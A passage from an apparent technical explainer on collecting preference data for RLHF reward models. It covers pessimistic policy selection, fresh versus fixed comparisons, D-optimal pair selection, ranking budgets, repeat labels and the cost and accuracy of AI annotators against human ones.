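Here $\hat r$ is the fitted score and $\phi(y)$ is the list of features of response $y$. The vector $v$ holds the features of a reference response, ideally a common one. The matrix $\Sigma$ records the directions in which the compared responses differed, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined. The discount is large when $y$ differs from the reference in ways that few comparisons tested. The multiplier $c$ shrinks as the data grow.

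With B as the reference, the low ends of the 95% confidence intervals are 0.86 for A and −3.7 for C, even if C won its comparison, so the pessimistic policy picks A. Zhu and colleagues prove that this policy's shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The data must cover the best response well but can include few comparisons of bad ones.

The theorem assumes that the score is a weighted sum of known features, so developers can't apply the formula directly to a large network. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy serves a similar purpose. That seems right when the starting policy wrote the responses that people compared. If another model wrote them, the trained policy can stay close to the starting policy and still produce responses unlike those in the data.

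Pessimism can also make a policy miss the best answer. If C were really the best, the policy would still avoid it, and someone would have to compare C again to discover the mistake.

### Fresh comparisons or a fixed set?

Policy training makes coverage worse as it goes on, because the policy starts writing responses unlike those in the original data. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses. They trained one policy that way and another on the same number of comparisons, all between the original model's responses. People then judged the two policies on 1,024 texts per task:

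| Task | Comparisons used | Preferred the policy trained on fresh comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% or 71% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |
| Cheerful story continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive story continuations | 5,000 | 52% |

The paper gives 71% for Reddit posts in its introduction and 64% in its table of results. Fresh data did better by either figure, but each policy came from a single training run, and runs varied a lot. In the same table, the policy trained on 60,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000. So part of the advantage of fresh data could be luck. The researchers also noticed that the policy trained on fixed data often wrote inaccurate summaries, as one would expect if its reward model was scoring unfamiliar text.

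The ties on the style tasks are easier to explain. Collecting four times as many comparisons also made no difference on these tasks, so a reward model could apparently learn what "cheerful" means from the original model's responses alone.

Continuous collection produced better summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues advised against making the process fully continuous. A bug in any one part stopped everything, and they could often find it only by switching the continuous system off. They recommended collecting comparisons in batches. Each batch is used to train the reward model, which is then frozen while the policy trains, and the next batch compares the new policy's responses. Meta followed much the same plan for Llama 2, with weekly batches.

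Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) returned to continuous updates in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* and reported a much larger gain. Their algorithm updates a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 choices. The reward model has several output layers, and the algorithm uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty to select which two responses to compare. The researchers also add a small positive number to every training signal, because earlier versions improved before collapsing. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy did as well as one trained in the standard way on 200,000.

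The researchers project that a million choices would eventually do the work of a billion, but nobody has run that experiment. Even the tenfold saving needs some discounting:

- No people took part. A reward model trained on human feedback made the choices by the Bradley–Terry formula, and the same model judged the final policies.
- The standard method drew all its responses from the starting policy, so the tenfold figure isn't a saving over collecting in batches.
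- The gain comes from frequent updates, the added number and the choice of pairs together. Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of it.

### What makes a comparison informative?

A developer who can choose the pairs has to decide whether close ones or clear ones are better. Consider a score that depends on one feature, such as accuracy, multiplied by an unknown weight. If two responses differ by $d$ in that feature and the better one wins with probability $p$, the comparison carries this much information about the weight:

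$$d^2\,p(1-p).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for an even contest, because the result of a foregone conclusion is no news. But with only one feature, an even contest means that $d$ is close to zero, so the comparison hardly tests accuracy at all. The best pair is a compromise:

| Gap in scores | Better response wins | Information, relative to the best pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
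| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 5% |

When preferences depend on several features, a pair that splits people about evenly can be very informative. If people split evenly between the accurate technical answer (B) and the simple rabbit story (C), the developer learns that accuracy and simplicity matter about equally. Two near-identical copies of A would also split people evenly, but the developer would learn nothing. So when choosing pairs, it matters more whether the responses differ in ways the existing data haven't tested than how evenly people would split.

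Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, turn this into a selection rule. For many features, the information in a set of comparisons is the matrix

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i (\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2})(\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2})^\top\,p_i(1-p_i),$$

where the current reward model supplies each $p_i$. The rule, called D-optimality, picks the set of pairs with the largest determinant of $\mathcal{I}$. Comparing A with B twice gives a determinant of zero, since those answers differ only in simplicity and the results say nothing about accuracy. Comparing A once with B and once with C tests both qualities and gives a positive determinant. In a neural network, the method takes the features from the layer just before the final score.

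The researchers tested eight selection methods with three language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, used each method to choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and retrained the reward model. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal selection ordered new responses better and more consistently than those trained with the alternatives, which included picking the pairs closest to 50–50 or those with the largest predicted gaps. Choosing fewer pairs per round and retraining more often also helped. The paper doesn't give a single percentage for labels saved, and the labels again came from existing reward models instead of people.

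This selection needs labels between rounds. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) choose every pair before labeling begins, which suits a company that sends one large order to a vendor. Without labels they can't estimate $p_i$, so they use only the differences in features. They prove that with $d$ features and $T$ comparisons, the worst shortfall on any prompt is on the order of $d/\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. But the guarantee holds only once $T$ reaches $d^2$. For the 1,280 features in Ziegler's GPT-2 model, that is about 1.6 million comparisons, more than Meta collected for Llama 2. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method works with fewer comparisons.

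*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee that depends on the particular problem instead of the worst case, which may be more useful on easy problems. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) borrow the Swiss tournament format from chess, where each round pairs players with similar records. Combined with a rule that favours informative pairings, this format beat the other methods they tried when the budget was small.

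Annotators differ too, so a developer could choose who judges a pair as well as which pair to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that do both, for example by sending a question to someone with relevant expertise. It also notes that researchers haven't fully studied how well these information formulas work for deep networks, a fair caution about every method based on $\mathcal{I}$.

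### Spending a fixed budget

A developer can buy more prompts or longer rankings. Suppose all the responses are about equally good, their features vary independently, and annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model. The information in a ranking of $k$ responses is then proportional to $k - H_k$, where $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$. That makes a ranking of four worth 3.8 separate pairs and a ranking of nine worth 12.3. We can set this against the work involved, using the average text lengths from Meta's chat data and OpenAI's summaries and the number of judgements needed to sort the responses in the worst case:

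| Responses ranked | Worth in pairs | Per 1,000 tokens read, chat | Per 1,000 tokens read, summaries | Per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 12.3 | 5.8 | 19.0 | 0.6 |

If reading takes most of the time, longer rankings are more efficient, especially for summaries of a long text. If deciding takes most of the time, pairs are slightly better. The table overstates the value of long rankings, though, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other and people tire. It also doesn't account for how many topics the comparisons cover, and a reward model learns little about tax advice from nine answers about the moon landing.

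Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a similar saving. Their method asks for human judgements only when the scoring functions that still fit the data disagree about a response, and then has people compare that response with a fixed reference many times. Using rankings of $k$ responses reduces the number of queries by a factor of order $k$. The proof relies on the independence of non-overlapping pairs within a Plackett–Luce ranking. To get four verdicts on A against B from one ranking, the developer would show an annotator four copies of each and treat the results as four separate opinions. A real annotator would notice the copies and repeat the same opinion four times. The researchers acknowledge that the saving may be an artefact of the Plackett–Luce model.

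Developers can also spend the budget on repeat labels for the same pair. Suppose annotators are right 84% of the time, an estimate based on InstructGPT's agreement rate that assumes every pair has a right answer. A majority vote of three is then right 93% of the time. But when errors are random, replacing one perfect label takes roughly $1/(2q-1)^2$ labels, where $q$ is the accuracy. That is 2.2 labels if each goes to a different pair, but 4.1 if each pair gets three labels and the majority decides. New pairs are therefore a better use of the training budget, as Stiennon's team assumed when it usually collected one label per pair. Repeats are still worth paying for in a test set, where a wrong label counts against a good reward model, and in a small sample that measures how often people contradict themselves.

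### AI annotators

The cheapest way to get more comparisons is to have a language model make them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that labeling a pair of Reddit summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human, not counting the cost of training annotators. For *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), GPT-3.5 made about 50,000 comparisons for $100, or 0.2 cents each, while 2,000 human comparisons cost $720, or 36 cents each. Prices and models have changed since, but nobody expects human comparisons to become cheaper than a model's.

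The same early studies measured how often GPT-3.5's choice matched a human reference label, and how often another person's did:

| Data | Another person | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca responses (Bansal and colleagues) | 62.7% | 60.5% |
| Reddit summaries (*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*) | 69% | 63% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data (*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*) | 70.1% | 72% |

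Even a 2023-era model agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. A judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other just by always picking the more popular response, so the last row doesn't necessarily mean the model has better judgment than the annotators.

The accuracy of AI labels also varies with the kind of prompt, which an average doesn't show. In *HRLAIF* (2024), people checked 500 AI-labelled pairs in each main category of prompt and found the labels much less accurate for problem-solving than for open questions, presumably because the AI annotator couldn't reliably solve the problems. Adding a multi-stage procedure for mathematics and multiple-choice questions raised overall accuracy by 9.75%.

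Given the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and the rule for noisy labels, an AI annotator only has to be right more than about 60% of the time for a dollar spent on its labels to buy more than a dollar spent on human labels. However, the rule assumes random errors, and a single model that rates confident wrong answers above hesitant right ones will do so in all 50,000 comparisons. People share biases too, but a varied group of annotators will include some people without a given bias.

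This suggests using AI labels by default and paying people to label the categories of comparisons that the AI systematically gets wrong. Finding those categories also takes human labels, though not many. A check of 500 pairs, like the ones in *HRLAIF*, measures the AI's accuracy in a category to within about four percentage points.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) automatically send a comparison to a strong language model only when an ordinary reward model is uncertain about it. The strong model reasons about its verdict and handles unfamiliar responses better, but it uses far more compute. A developer could send the same uncertain cases to a person. However, a reward model can be confidently wrong about a response that exploits a bias in its training data, and this method would miss such cases.

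### What are human rankings still used for?

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trains reward models, people label a "gold" set of pairs, and those labels guide AI models that label many more. The project then collects more labels where the reward model is weak. The researchers found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. Stating in advance which preference a pair was about improved the AI labels. The researchers also acknowledge that their human annotators weren't experts in every kind of mathematics and coding problem, so an AI model may judge some pairs better than a person does.

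In DeepMind's experiment, people's choices trained a large reward model, which then supplied all the choices for a smaller policy. The project on research reports that reached 71.4% agreement used experts' comparisons to learn a rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each question. People also judge finished models just before release, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the GPT-4o update.

These cases fit Lambert's account, in which human preferences are used for whatever programs can't check, though they aren't a survey of the industry. In several of them, people's comparisons train or check an automatic judge instead of training the policy directly. One careless human label may then affect many AI labels, which is a good reason to spend some of the money saved by using AI annotators on slower, better-paid human ones.
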